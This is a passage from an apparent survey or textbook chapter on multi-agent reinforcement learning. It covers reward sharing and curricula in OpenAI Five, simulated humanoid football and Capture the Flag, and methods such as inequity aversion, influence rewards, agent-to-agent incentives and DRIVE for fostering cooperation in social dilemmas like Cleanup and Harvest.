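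The division of reward determines when a hero benefits from helping a teammate. If a hero gives up 1 point of its own reward so that a teammate gains y points, the hero's final reward rises only if y is greater than (5 − 4τ)/τ. The teammate has to gain more than 21 points at τ = 0.2, more than 2.25 at τ = 0.8, and more than 1 at τ = 1. When team spirit is low, heroes have almost no reason to make even sacrifices that would clearly help the team. Researchers have tried similar reward sharing in social dilemmas, where no single designer has given the group a shared goal of winning.

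In OpenAI Five's main training run, τ rose from 0.3 to 1. (OpenAI's 2018 post says it rose from 0 to 1, but it describes a version that predates the main run.) The designers wanted τ to end at 1 because the team wins or loses together. Early in training, however, each hero still has to learn basic skills such as collecting gold and surviving a fight. At τ = 1, a hero who does something right receives only a fifth of the reward, mixed with the results of four teammates who are playing almost at random. A lower τ makes the learning signal less noisy.

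The designers also lengthened the time over which future rewards count, from one minute of game time to 14, by moving the discount factor closer to 1. Like team spirit, this gave the agents an easier learning problem before the one the designers cared about.

### Results against human players

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the annual Dota championship. On April 13, 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the reigning champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of those wins, the opponents abandoned the game, as people often do when they expect to lose. Without these games, the win rate is 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

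### Football in three stages

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) trained players that had fewer teammates to coordinate with than the Dota 2 agents but much harder movements to learn. Teams of two play 45-second matches in MuJoCo, the physics engine also used for hide-and-seek. Each player sets all 56 joint controls of its humanoid body every 30 milliseconds. The ball bounces off the edges of the pitch, there are no fouls, and players may handle the ball.

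The first stage taught movement by imitation. The researchers recorded about an hour and 45 minutes of people acting out football scenes and cut the recordings into clips of four to eight seconds. They trained a separate policy to imitate each clip, then trained a single network, the motor module, to reproduce what all of these policies did. The module turns a list of 60 numbers, called a motor intention, into joint commands that suit the body's current position. After this stage they froze the module, and a player's policy chose motor intentions instead of joint commands, so even random choices tended to produce something like human movement.

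The researchers next trained single players on four drills: following a moving target, dribbling the ball to follow a moving target, shooting within three touches, and kicking the ball to a distant spot. They trained a population of players on each drill, in most cases for five billion steps, and kept the best one. For each drill, they then trained a second network, called a drill prior, to imitate that player without seeing the target. The dribbling prior therefore captures how to dribble but not where to go.

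In the last stage, a population of 16 agents played full matches against each other, with two copies of one agent forming each team. The players received rewards for goals and smaller ones for running towards the ball and moving it towards the opponents' goal. They also received a penalty when their behaviour differed from all four drill priors. The penalty was small if a player behaved like any one of them, so players could switch between running and shooting as the game required. Training adjusted the weights of these rewards and penalties automatically. At intervals, the agent with the worst match results copied another agent's network and received slightly altered reward and penalty weights. This stage took 80 billion steps, or six weeks.

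### Measuring teamwork

One excellent player can win matches alone, so results by themselves say little about cooperation. Liu and colleagues used several more direct measures, all taken in games against 13 agents that had no part in the training:

| Measure | What it records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | share of the time in which exactly one teammate is within two metres of the ball | fell at first, then rose above 0.85 |
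| Passing | share of touches that are passes of at least five metres | rose to 6%, with about 40% of passes longer than ten metres |
| Off-ball scoring opportunity | how good a scoring position the receiver of a long pass is in, a statistic from the analysis of human football | rose significantly |
| Probe score | how often a player in a set situation kicks towards the side where its teammate is | fell below 50% early on, then rose to 60% |

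They also moved one object at a time to a random place on the pitch and measured how much a player's choice of action changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, it had less than five times as much effect as moving the teammate and about ten times as much as moving an opponent.

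In the first 24 hours, the players learned to run, get up and win the ball, and both teammates crowded around it. After that, they began to spread out and pass. None of the rewards were for passing or good positioning, so the researchers attribute the teamwork to the pressure of playing against improving opponents.

A team with one lazy agent that never goes near the ball would also score very well on division of labour, though the passing and positioning figures make that explanation unlikely here. The probe score is modest, since a player that ignored its teammate would choose the correct side about half the time. Because both teammates were copies of one agent, the results do not show whether a player could cooperate with any other teammate.

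### Capture the Flag and evolved rewards

DeepMind had already used evolution to set rewards in a team game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of Quake III Arena. The game awards points for events such as flag captures, and each agent had its own weights for turning these points into a reward. Reinforcement learning made each agent better at earning its own reward. In a slower outer loop, the researchers replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, including their reward weights, and judged strength only by winning. On maps new to both sides, pairs of these agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of human players. Two professional game testers won only 25% of their games against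 a fixed pair of agents, even after 12 hours of practice. An agent with hand-tuned rewards levelled off below strong human players, and one rewarded only for winning learned nothing. But the hand-tuned agent trained in ordinary self-play, without a varied population of partners, so the evolved rewards may not explain the whole difference.

### Was the curriculum needed?

The usual test is an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of the method, train again and compare the results. Liu and colleagues did this with three populations per variant. Without the drill priors, the players did badly in all three. In two, they never learned to run and rolled across the pitch instead. In the third, they ran but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. When the researchers kept the drills but rewarded only goals, the players learned to score, but they moved slowly and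 could not get up after a fall. Drills and shaped rewards both mattered a great deal, at least within this amount of training.

Every variant included the motor module, so the ablations provide no evidence on whether the players needed the motion-capture stage, although the project's human-like movement depends most on that stage. The researchers also did not change the order of training, for example by mixing drills with matches from the beginning, so they showed that drills help but not that they have to come first.

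For Dota 2, the evidence comes mostly from small experiments that cover about a week of early training. Berner and colleagues rated agents on TrueSkill, a scale similar to Elo on which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. Agents rewarded only for winning or losing reached 155, compared with about 100 for a simple hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat OG. These win-only agents learned much more slowly than agents with the shaped reward, but they also had a time horizon of an hour instead of three minutes, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Nobody ran them for long enough to find out whether they would have caught up. In a one-on-one version of the game, OpenAI found that training without shaping was about ten times slower but still reached the level of semi-professional players.

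The argument for raising team spirit (τ) gradually has been only partly tested. Heroes that shared no reward (τ = 0) learned fastest early in training, up to a rating of about 125, and τ = 0.5 was best at ratings of 150 to 175. This fits the designers' reasons for starting low. They expected τ = 1 to work best later, but they did not compare a gradual increase with a constant value over a full training run.

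A second full run, called Rerun, used the final version of the game from the start. During the ten months of the main run, OpenAI had kept adding heroes, items and observations, which the researchers describe as ordinary engineering and not an attempt to build the perfect curriculum. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and its agents won more than 98% of their games against the original OpenAI Five, so adding the parts of the game one by one had been unnecessary. Rerun still changed the reward gradually, but it had raised τ only to 0.8 when it overtook the original, so full reward sharing was not essential either.

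Order did matter for one item, the Divine Rapier, which drops when its owner dies and can then be taken by the enemy. In Rerun, the agents got worse once they started using it, but kept improving when the researchers banned it. The original agents had coped with it, perhaps because it was introduced after τ had reached 1. The researchers suspect that such a valuable item made individual rewards too unpredictable to learn from, but they did not test this.

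The agents developed a habit of moving as a group of five along one of the three lanes that connect the bases. This worked well in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random in training and penalising them for leaving, but a later ablation showed that this rule had made little difference. OpenAI wrote that it had expected the project to need sophisticated new algorithms, but found that it mainly needed scale.

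### How a shaped reward fixes a style of play

The small class of extra rewards that is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged has a particular form. Suppose the designers assign every state a score Φ and pay the agent γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step. Over two steps, the discounted payments add up to

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle state cancels out. Over a whole episode, only the first and last states remain, and if the last one has a score of 0, the extra rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the guarantee for this kind of shaping in 1999. Berner and colleagues based their reward loosely on this method but note that the guarantee does not apply. A hero keeps the reward for gold even after losing the gold. A policy that collects a lot of gold and wins slightly less often can therefore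 get a higher return than one that wins more.

The researchers accidentally found direct evidence that the reward used in training did not fully match winning. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. Training had not found this improvement, probably because it maximised a shaped reward that was about the same with and without the change.

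This kind of gap can produce a lasting style of play. Early versions of OpenAI Five sought large group fights instead of gathering resources, which led to quick wins or drawn-out defeats. The final version still relied on group fights, and it moved heroes around the map much more often than people do. The researchers think the shaped reward probably influenced this style, but they could not measure how much. As a rough comparison, the agents rewarded only for winning played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate their fights near the end. This is about what one would expect of agents that receive no reward until the game ends.

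In simulated football, Liu and colleagues tried to improve teamwork by adding rewards for kicking the ball towards a teammate and for spreading out over the pitch. The players' movement and ball control stayed about the same, but on average the ball travelled towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly, and the teams won less. They concluded that it is hard to design rewards that reliably encourage teamwork, and that conflicting rewards can make players worse. Evolution was supposed to correct badly chosen reward weights, but it seemed to work less well with more of them, perhaps because a population of 16 agents was too small.

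Agents also learn useful behaviors that their designers don't reward. OpenAI's designers rewarded their one-on-one Dota 2 agent for creep blocking, which means standing in front of one's own minor units to slow them down. A later two-against-two agent learned to do this without that reward, after a team member left it training while he was on holiday.

### Curricula since 2025

Researchers still write stages by hand, especially for physical control. In the drone races of *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the opponents are invisible and impossible to hit at first, so each drone learns to fly the course alone. Later they become visible and solid. The gates start at twice their normal size and shrink, and the share of episodes that begin at the starting line rises from 5% to 95%. Like the football drills, these stages spare the agents from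 learning basic control and tactics at the same time.

Designers can also add learners in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) trains agents to retrieve pellets together. Two agents learn first, and the others then join one at a time and learn from scratch while the policies of the earlier ones stay fixed. Because only one agent is changing, each newcomer learns in a stable environment, without the non-stationarity that makes independent learning difficult. The researchers use this mainly for groups of more than four, where the agents get in each other's way. But the older agents cannot adapt to the newcomers, so an early habit that suits a pair may persist in a larger group.

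Automatic methods choose the next task for the agent, but many need an extra model to estimate which tasks it is ready to learn from, as *cMALC-D* (2025) points out. Self-paced learning avoids this by ordering the tasks according to the agent's own performance. Another recent approach uses a pretrained model to choose tasks, such as the language model in *cMALC-D*. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) uses models that process images and text to write both the reward and the curriculum for a driving policy, based on its past rates of success, collision and running out of time. Automating both makes sense because the reward and the tasks interacted closely in Dota 2, but a model's guess about good driving can lock the policy into one style, just as a designer's guess can.

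Pantè and colleagues, whose video-based method chose the StarCraft tasks described earlier, provide the most direct evidence that a team of agents can learn without hand-ordered stages, although people had built the battles from which the model chose. Designers no longer need to write the sequence by hand when a simulator offers a range of tasks and there is a reliable way to judge progress. They still have good reason to write the early stages when agents must first master a difficult body or vehicle, because random exploration rarely gets far enough to produce progress that any method could judge.

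## Cleanup and Harvest: self-interested agents sharing a resource

The Dota 2 heroes and the simulated footballers shared an objective with their teammates, so their designers could pool the rewards. In a social dilemma, the agents' interests conflict. The prisoner's dilemma reduces this conflict to a table in which cooperating is a single action. In a simulated world, cooperating takes a sequence of actions, so an agent has to learn how to find apples, clean a river or aim a beam while also learning whether helping the others increases its own reward.

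### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, carried the dilemma over from the table to such worlds. Their definition starts from the four payoffs of a two-player game. A game is a social dilemma if (with the numbers from the earlier prisoner's dilemma table in brackets):

- mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection (3 > 1) and more than being exploited (3 > 0);
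- mutual cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other (3 > 2.5);
- players have a reason to defect, which can be greed (5 > 3, so exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it), fear (1 > 0, so mutual defection pays more than being exploited), or both.

A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if it has a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies whose returns against each other fit this pattern. Cooperation is usually a matter of degree in such games, so researchers have to pick a measure of behaviour and set thresholds on it.

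In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. The shooter gets no reward for this, but can collect apples without competition until the other agent returns. Leibo and colleagues trained two independent Q-learners for 40 million steps in many versions of the game and counted how often they fired. The agents fired often when apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time, and rarely when apples were plentiful.

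The researchers then treated the peaceful policies as cooperators and the aggressive ones as defectors, and played them against each other to fill in payoff tables. Most of the tables that showed a dilemma showed a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents each earned more reward than a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one, because they took turns removing each other and so each had some time alone with the apples.

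In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is higher if both are there. Raising the bonus for a joint capture or widening the distance made the wolves hunt together more often. Either they met first and hunted as a pair, or one found the prey and waited for the other.

Gathering and Wolfpack can produce the same payoff table, but larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behavior is harder to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than catching prey alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings a benefit only later. More capable or more patient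 learners are therefore not necessarily more cooperative, which one could not have predicted from the payoff table.

### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Two players are too few for many real dilemmas, such as overfishing. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied larger groups that harvest a shared resource. Since no single number describes how such a group is doing, they used four:

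| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | the collective return |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means that all agents earn the same |
| Sustainability | the average time step at which agents collect rewards |
| Peace | how many agents, on average, are in play and not suspended after a hit |

If three agents earn 4 each and two earn nothing, equality is 0.6. Sustainability is at most 100 for a group that strips an orchard in the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode, and about 500 for a group that picks at a steady rate.

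*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two five-agent games that have since become standard tests. In both, an apple gives a reward of 1 and each agent sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares. Agents can also fine each other with a beam, which reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty square has a 5% chance of growing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, 2% if two are, and 0.5% if one is. If the agents pick every apple in a patch, none grow back there for the rest of the episode.

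In Cleanup, the orchard depends on a separate river that fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and they stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Episodes start beyond that point, so no agent can earn any reward until one leaves the orchard to clean the river, which earns no reward itself.

Economists call Harvest a commons dilemma, in which people are tempted to take too much, and Cleanup a public goods dilemma, in which they are tempted to contribute too little.

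### Why independent learners fail

Suppose an agent in Harvest stands next to the last apple of a patch. Eating it gives an immediate reward of 1. Leaving it would let the patch recover, but at first each neighbouring square grows an apple only about once in 200 steps, and any of the five agents might eat the new apples. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues used, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 13% of an immediate one. An agent that overpicks therefore gets its reward at once, while most of the loss comes later and falls on the other agents.

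In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues trained independent learners on a version of Harvest, starting with one agent and adding others one at a time. A single agent earned more than any larger group. Groups of two to four still managed the orchard well in all five training runs. With five to seven agents, the return collapsed because each agent bore a smaller share of the damage it did.

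Agents in Cleanup face two separate obstacles to cooperation. First, untrained agents may never find out that cleaning is useful, since they have to clean for many steps in a row before the first apple grows. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, report a return of 0 for a whole group of independent learners. Willis and colleagues avoided this problem by first teaching each agent, alone, to clean and to harvest, but the second obstacle, the incentive problem, remained. Three of seven agents cleaned at the start of the episode, left for the orchard as soon as apples appeared, and returned to cleaning only when the apples had stopped growing.

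Hughes and colleagues reject the obvious fix, a team reward, because Sunehag and colleagues had found that it can produce lazy agents. They also wanted to explain how cooperation can arise among self-interested individuals, and a team reward gives agents a shared interest from the start.

### Inequity aversion: envy and guilt as rewards

Hughes and colleagues started from a theory that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often give up money for a fairer outcome. An agent's reward r is reduced whenever others have more than it does (envy) and whenever it has more than others (guilt). For agent i in a group of N:

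U(i) = r(i) − α/(N−1) · Σ max(r(j) − r(i), 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(r(i) − r(j), 0)

The sums run over all other agents j. The weight α sets the strength of envy and β the strength of guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose that three of five agents have picked four apples each while the other two cleaned the river and earned nothing. For a picker, nobody is ahead and two agents are behind by 4:

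U = 4 − (0.05/4) · (4 + 4) = 3.9

For a cleaner, three agents are ahead by 4:

U = 0 − (5/4) · (4 + 4 + 4) = −15

With these weights, guilt reduces the pickers' reward only slightly, while envy reduces the cleaners' reward a lot. But this calculation covers a single moment. Agents in a Markov game earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of reward that decay at each step, and they subtract the penalty at every step. If a total kept 95% of its value per step (a figure chosen here for illustration), one apple would keep the agent that picked it ahead for many steps. If the other four agents stayed at zero, the guilt over that apple would add up to 0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 1, the apple's full value.

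Guilt and envy helped in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents reached a high collective return, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. Cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its lead, because it produces apples for others. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining an agent for picking apples does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to keep the orchard alive. It fined the agents that took the most apples, and they learned to take less. The group lost a large part of its earnings to these fines of 50, so the fix looks much more successful when measured by apples eaten than by collective return.

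When the researchers delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. This is good evidence for their explanation that the signal works by immediately penalizing actions whose harmful effects appear hundreds of steps later.

Guilt has a weakness that a short calculation makes visible. Let defectors earn d and cooperators c in the short term, with d greater than c, and let x of N agents cooperate. The average payoff is then d − (d − c)·x/N. A defector whose guilt has strength g and grows with its distance from this average gets

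d − g·(d − c)·x/N

This falls below c only if g·x/N is greater than 1, so guilt can sustain cooperation only where enough agents already cooperate. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning produces enough cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest. They also found that agents with guilt are easy to exploit, and that cooperation in Cleanup required nearly every agent in the group to have guilt.

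### Combining altruism and fairness

Running totals also look backwards. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, although apples are about to grow for everyone. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore apply their formula to the returns that agents go on to earn. For two agents it is

u = (α · own^ρ + (1 − α) · other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

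In this formula, α sets how selfish the agent is, not how envious, and ρ sets how much it dislikes inequality. When α = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the formula is a plain average, so returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5, the same as returns of 5 and 5. If ρ is −1 instead, returns of 5 and 5 are still worth 5, but returns of 9 and 1 are worth only 1.8.

In both Cleanup and Harvest, agents with this reward earned a higher collective return, and divided it more equally, than standard learners and inequity-averse agents. The altruistic part led agents to contribute to the public good, and the fairness part led them to do so mutually. But Wei and colleagues both added altruism and made the reward forward-looking, so we cannot tell from the comparison with inequity aversion how much each change contributed.

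### Rewarding influence

Jaques and colleagues proposed in 2019 to reward agents for influencing each other. Agent A considers the other actions it could have taken and asks how B would have responded to them. A's extra reward is the distance between two probability distributions:

influence of A on B = KL( B's action probabilities given what A did ‖ B's action probabilities averaged over everything A might have done )

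KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose A moves or stands still with equal probability, and B heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if A moves and 0.1 if A stands still. Averaged over A's two actions, B's probability of heading there is 0.5, so A's influence when it moves is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If B ignores A, the influence is 0.

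Agents with this reward earned a higher collective return than standard learners in both Cleanup and Harvest. According to Wei and colleagues' summary, influence also led to meaningful communication. In one case analysed by Jaques and colleagues, an agent moved only when it was going for apples, so others could tell from its movement whether there were apples outside their own view. This is plausibly because A can influence B only if B finds A's actions worth attending to, which gives A a reason to be informative. However, the formula does not include B's welfare, so an agent that made others flee from its beam would also score well on influence.

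### Agents that pay each other

Gifting, which Lupu and Precup introduced in 2020, adds an action that lets one agent reward another. Its effect depends on whether agents have a reason to give. Wang and colleagues found in 2021 that gifts made agents more likely to settle on the better outcome in coordination games, where nobody gains by deviating once everyone cooperates. In a social dilemma, the giver also needs to know that the gift will change the recipient's behaviour.

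Yang and colleagues built this in with Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), also published in 2020. Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a second network that decides how much to reward the others for their actions. The agent adjusts these rewards according to how they change what the recipients learn, and how that learning changes its own return. LIO is a form of opponent shaping, which researchers first developed for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

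Yang and colleagues tested LIO in the game Escape Room. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses the same game with five agents. If at least three pull a lever in the same step, losing 1 each, a door opens and every agent standing at it earns 10. The group's best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish learners earn 0, because pulling the lever rewards only other agents. An agent at the door could gain by offering three others slightly more than 1 each, since it would give up a little over 3 to earn 10. LIO agents find incentives of this kind, and according to Wei and colleagues they reach a nearly optimal division of labour.

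### Randomised reward sharing

All of these repairs keep the agents' social preferences constant throughout training. Bowen Baker of OpenAI, who had led the hide-and-seek study, varied them instead in a 2020 method called randomised uncertain social preferences. New weights at the start of each episode determine how much of each agent's reward goes to the others. In one episode, agent A might receive 70% of its own reward and 30% of B's, and in the next none of B's. Each agent gets only a noisy reading of the weights, and the amount of noise also varies.

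An agent in this setting can't be sure who is on its side, so it has to judge the others by their actions. Baker found that agents learned to return favours, to treat others according to how they had treated third parties, and to form teams. These habits led to better outcomes for the group in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in more complex games that unfold over time. The designers created the uncertainty that makes reciprocity useful, but they did not reward reciprocity directly.

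### How much self-interest a dilemma tolerates

Most of these methods have a weight that somebody must choose. Willis and colleagues asked for the smallest change to selfish rewards that resolves a given dilemma. In their scheme, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own return and divides the rest equally among the others, which is Dota 2's team spirit in a different notation. Agents are selfish at s = 1 and have a team reward at s = 1/n. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which all agents still prefer to cooperate, so a game with a high level needs little sharing.

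To estimate the self-interest level, Willis and colleagues started with agents that had already learned to be selfish, because cooperation that emerges from that start is unlikely to be an accident. They then lowered s in stages, training the agents for 18 million steps at each stage. In the seven-agent version of Harvest, the average collective return was 208 at s = 0.46, 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29, where the selfish habits broke down. They therefore put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. At 0.29, an apple that another agent eats is worth 40% as much to an agent as one it eats itself. Their estimate for Cleanup is 0.25 to 0.29, but the boundary is less sharp because the return rose gradually as s fell.

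The level also depends on the agents' earlier training. Agents that had trained only alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s than the estimated level, but more slowly. Even the cooperating groups in Harvest earned less than one agent that had the orchard to itself, so sharing rewards resolved the conflict of interest but did not stop the seven agents from getting in each other's way.

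The method also showed that one game, Externality Mushrooms, is not a dilemma. Red mushrooms are worth 1 only to the eater, and green ones are worth 2, split among all five agents. Sharing rewards did not improve the collective return, even though the game looks like a test of generosity. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats green mushrooms benefits later when others eat the new ones. Independent learners that failed to eat green mushrooms did so out of short-sightedness rather than selfishness.

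### Faster experiments with SocialJax

Estimates of this kind need a lot of training, and the usual implementations of the games are slow. SocialJax reimplements nine such games, most from the Melting Pot test suite, to run on graphics processors. A single copy of Cleanup runs at about 1,100 steps per second, slower than the original's 2,700, but 4,096 copies running in parallel together reach about 610,000. Guo and colleagues report that training is at least 50 times faster overall. In a simple two-player game, a billion steps took under 3 hours, compared with about 150 hours for the faster of two standard setups.

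They used this speed to try several degrees of reward sharing in every game. The ratio in the table is the value to an agent of another's reward compared with the same reward of its own, so 0 is selfish and 1 is a team reward. The figures are average returns:

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
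| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together, a little reward sharing is enough. In Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value when an agent gives them away, any reduction in reward sharing greatly lowers the group's return. Agents in Cleanup do best with an intermediate amount of reward sharing, which the researchers attribute to the credit assignment problem that comes with a full team reward. However, returns in Cleanup varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 340 at the best ratio.

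The best ratio for Cleanup matches the estimate by Willis and colleagues, whose s = 0.25 among seven agents also makes another agent's apple worth half of one's own. The Harvest results differ, since Willis and colleagues needed a ratio of only 0.4, while the open map in SocialJax needed a full team reward. On two other Harvest maps, where agents can guard the rooms that hold the apples, 0.75 was enough. The self-interest level seems to be a property of a particular map, learning algorithm and training schedule, not of a dilemma in general.

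Guo and colleagues also trained agents with a social value orientation, a reward that penalises an agent when the split between its own and the others' rewards departs from a target. With a fully altruistic target, agents earned high returns in most games. But in Harvest some left apples for others, and in extreme cases no agent picked any. The agents then score as highly cooperative on a measure that counts the remaining apples.

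### Incentives when the rewards change

Envy, guilt and payments all have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from defecting, so a method tuned to one set of rewards may fail when the rewards change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, examine this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1, mutual defection −2, defecting against a cooperator 0 and cooperating with a defector −3. Inserting these numbers into their formulas for a single round gives:

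| Method | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Inequity aversion (α = 5, β = 0.05) | −1 | −0.15 | −18 | −2 |
| Fixed tokens worth 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| DRIVE | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |

Inequity aversion hardly reduces the temptation to defect, and it makes being exploited six times as bad. To remove the temptation, β would have to be at least 1/3. An earlier method, MATE, uses fixed tokens that make cooperation at least as good as defection in every case. But if all the payoffs become ten times as large while the token stays at 1, two cooperators get −8 each and a defector facing a cooperator gets −1, so defecting is better again.

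DRIVE, proposed by Altmann and colleagues, calculates incentives from the agents' own rewards. An agent whose reward is at least as good as it expected reports that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts it from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The sender adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If a defector earned 0 and its victim's current and average rewards are both −3, the difference is −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the victim with 0. Multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies the difference by ten.

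In 20 training runs per setting, DRIVE kept agents cooperating while the researchers made the rewards grow, shrink, jump or oscillate. MATE did as well when the rewards were constant but broke down in nearly all the other conditions. LIO withstood the changes in a four-agent coin game but got worse elsewhere.

A defector effectively receives its victim's average reward, so the two agents fully exchange payoffs only if the victim has been exploited throughout. An agent that defects once against a partner averaging −1 gets about −1, the same as for cooperating. DRIVE also depends on honest reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a neighbour could impose undeserved penalties by lying about the difference. Cooperation is less emergent here than in Baker's experiments, because the exchange rule changes the game so that cooperating is the better choice.

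### Whose rewards can an agent see?

The main objection to these repairs is that they rely on reward information that agents may not have outside a simulator. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the running total of every other agent's rewards. Wei and colleagues need the others' returns, reward sharing needs a way to transfer rewards, and DRIVE needs agents to disclose them. All of this is easy to program in a simulator, but outside it each learner's reward is private. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to each other. Hughes and colleagues argue against a team reward partly because an agent may not have access to the group's rewards, for instance for privacy reasons, yet their own agents depend on the same information.

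The objection is weaker where the payoff is money. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a fixed share of their profits, which accountants can check. The objection also does not apply to every method. Social influence requires only the other agents' actions, and in one version by Jaques and colleagues, each agent predicts those actions with a model it learns by watching the others.

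Mohamed and colleagues reply that an agent can estimate how others are doing from its own experience. It learns a model that predicts its own reward from its observation, action and next observation. It then feeds another agent's observations and actions into this model to estimate what reward it would have received in the other's place. These estimates replace the others' true rewards in an ordinary social preference, such as inequity aversion or a simple benevolence that values the others' average outcome. The agent can also use its critic to estimate the other's expected future reward.

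The experiments compared these agents with standard learners and with agents that saw the true rewards, over eight training runs per method. In Escape Room, the best agents with estimated rewards reached the optimum of 17. In Cleanup, they matched the agents that saw the true rewards, and with inequity aversion they did better. The agents with true rewards saw only past rewards, so cleaners seemed badly off to them, and a strong aversion to being ahead made them stop eating. The look-ahead corrects this because the critic has learned that a clean river soon leads to apples.

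The most productive group in Cleanup, made up of benevolent agents that saw the true rewards, collected 1,530 apples, but it fell short if the intended goal includes fairness. Its poorest member earned nothing for the whole run, and two agents did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent took roughly a fifth of them and did roughly a fifth of the work.

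Results were weaker in Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest for seven agents. Benevolent agents with estimated rewards doubled the return of standard learners. Agents with true rewards earned even more, but one agent received most of the benefit. Inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards ended with a collective return of −1,935, because they almost stopped harvesting or kept fining each other. The same mechanism had preserved the orchard in the work of Hughes and colleagues, so small differences seem to determine whether punishment helps the group or becomes a destructive feud.

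The reply answers only part of the objection. During training, each agent still receives all the others' observations and actions, and a car manufacturer would be as reluctant to share its camera recordings as its objectives. All agents in the main experiments also earn the same reward for the same event, so an agent that models its own reward well also models the others' rewards well. When agents could see only the squares around them, the look-ahead estimates of the others' prospects became inaccurate, and cooperation among inequity-averse agents collapsed. Benevolent agents that used the estimates to weight their policy updates, instead of adding them to the reward, continued to cooperate.

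Mohamed and colleagues also tested a group in which two of the five agents in Cleanup valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, which deliberately made it inaccurate for agents to estimate the others' rewards from their own. Agents that did so still divided the returns more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards, but no method gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

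## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: agents that influence each other's learning

Most methods tried in Cleanup and Harvest change the agents' rewards. Other research keeps each agent's reward selfish and relies on the agents meeting again, usually in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can respond to the other's earlier moves.

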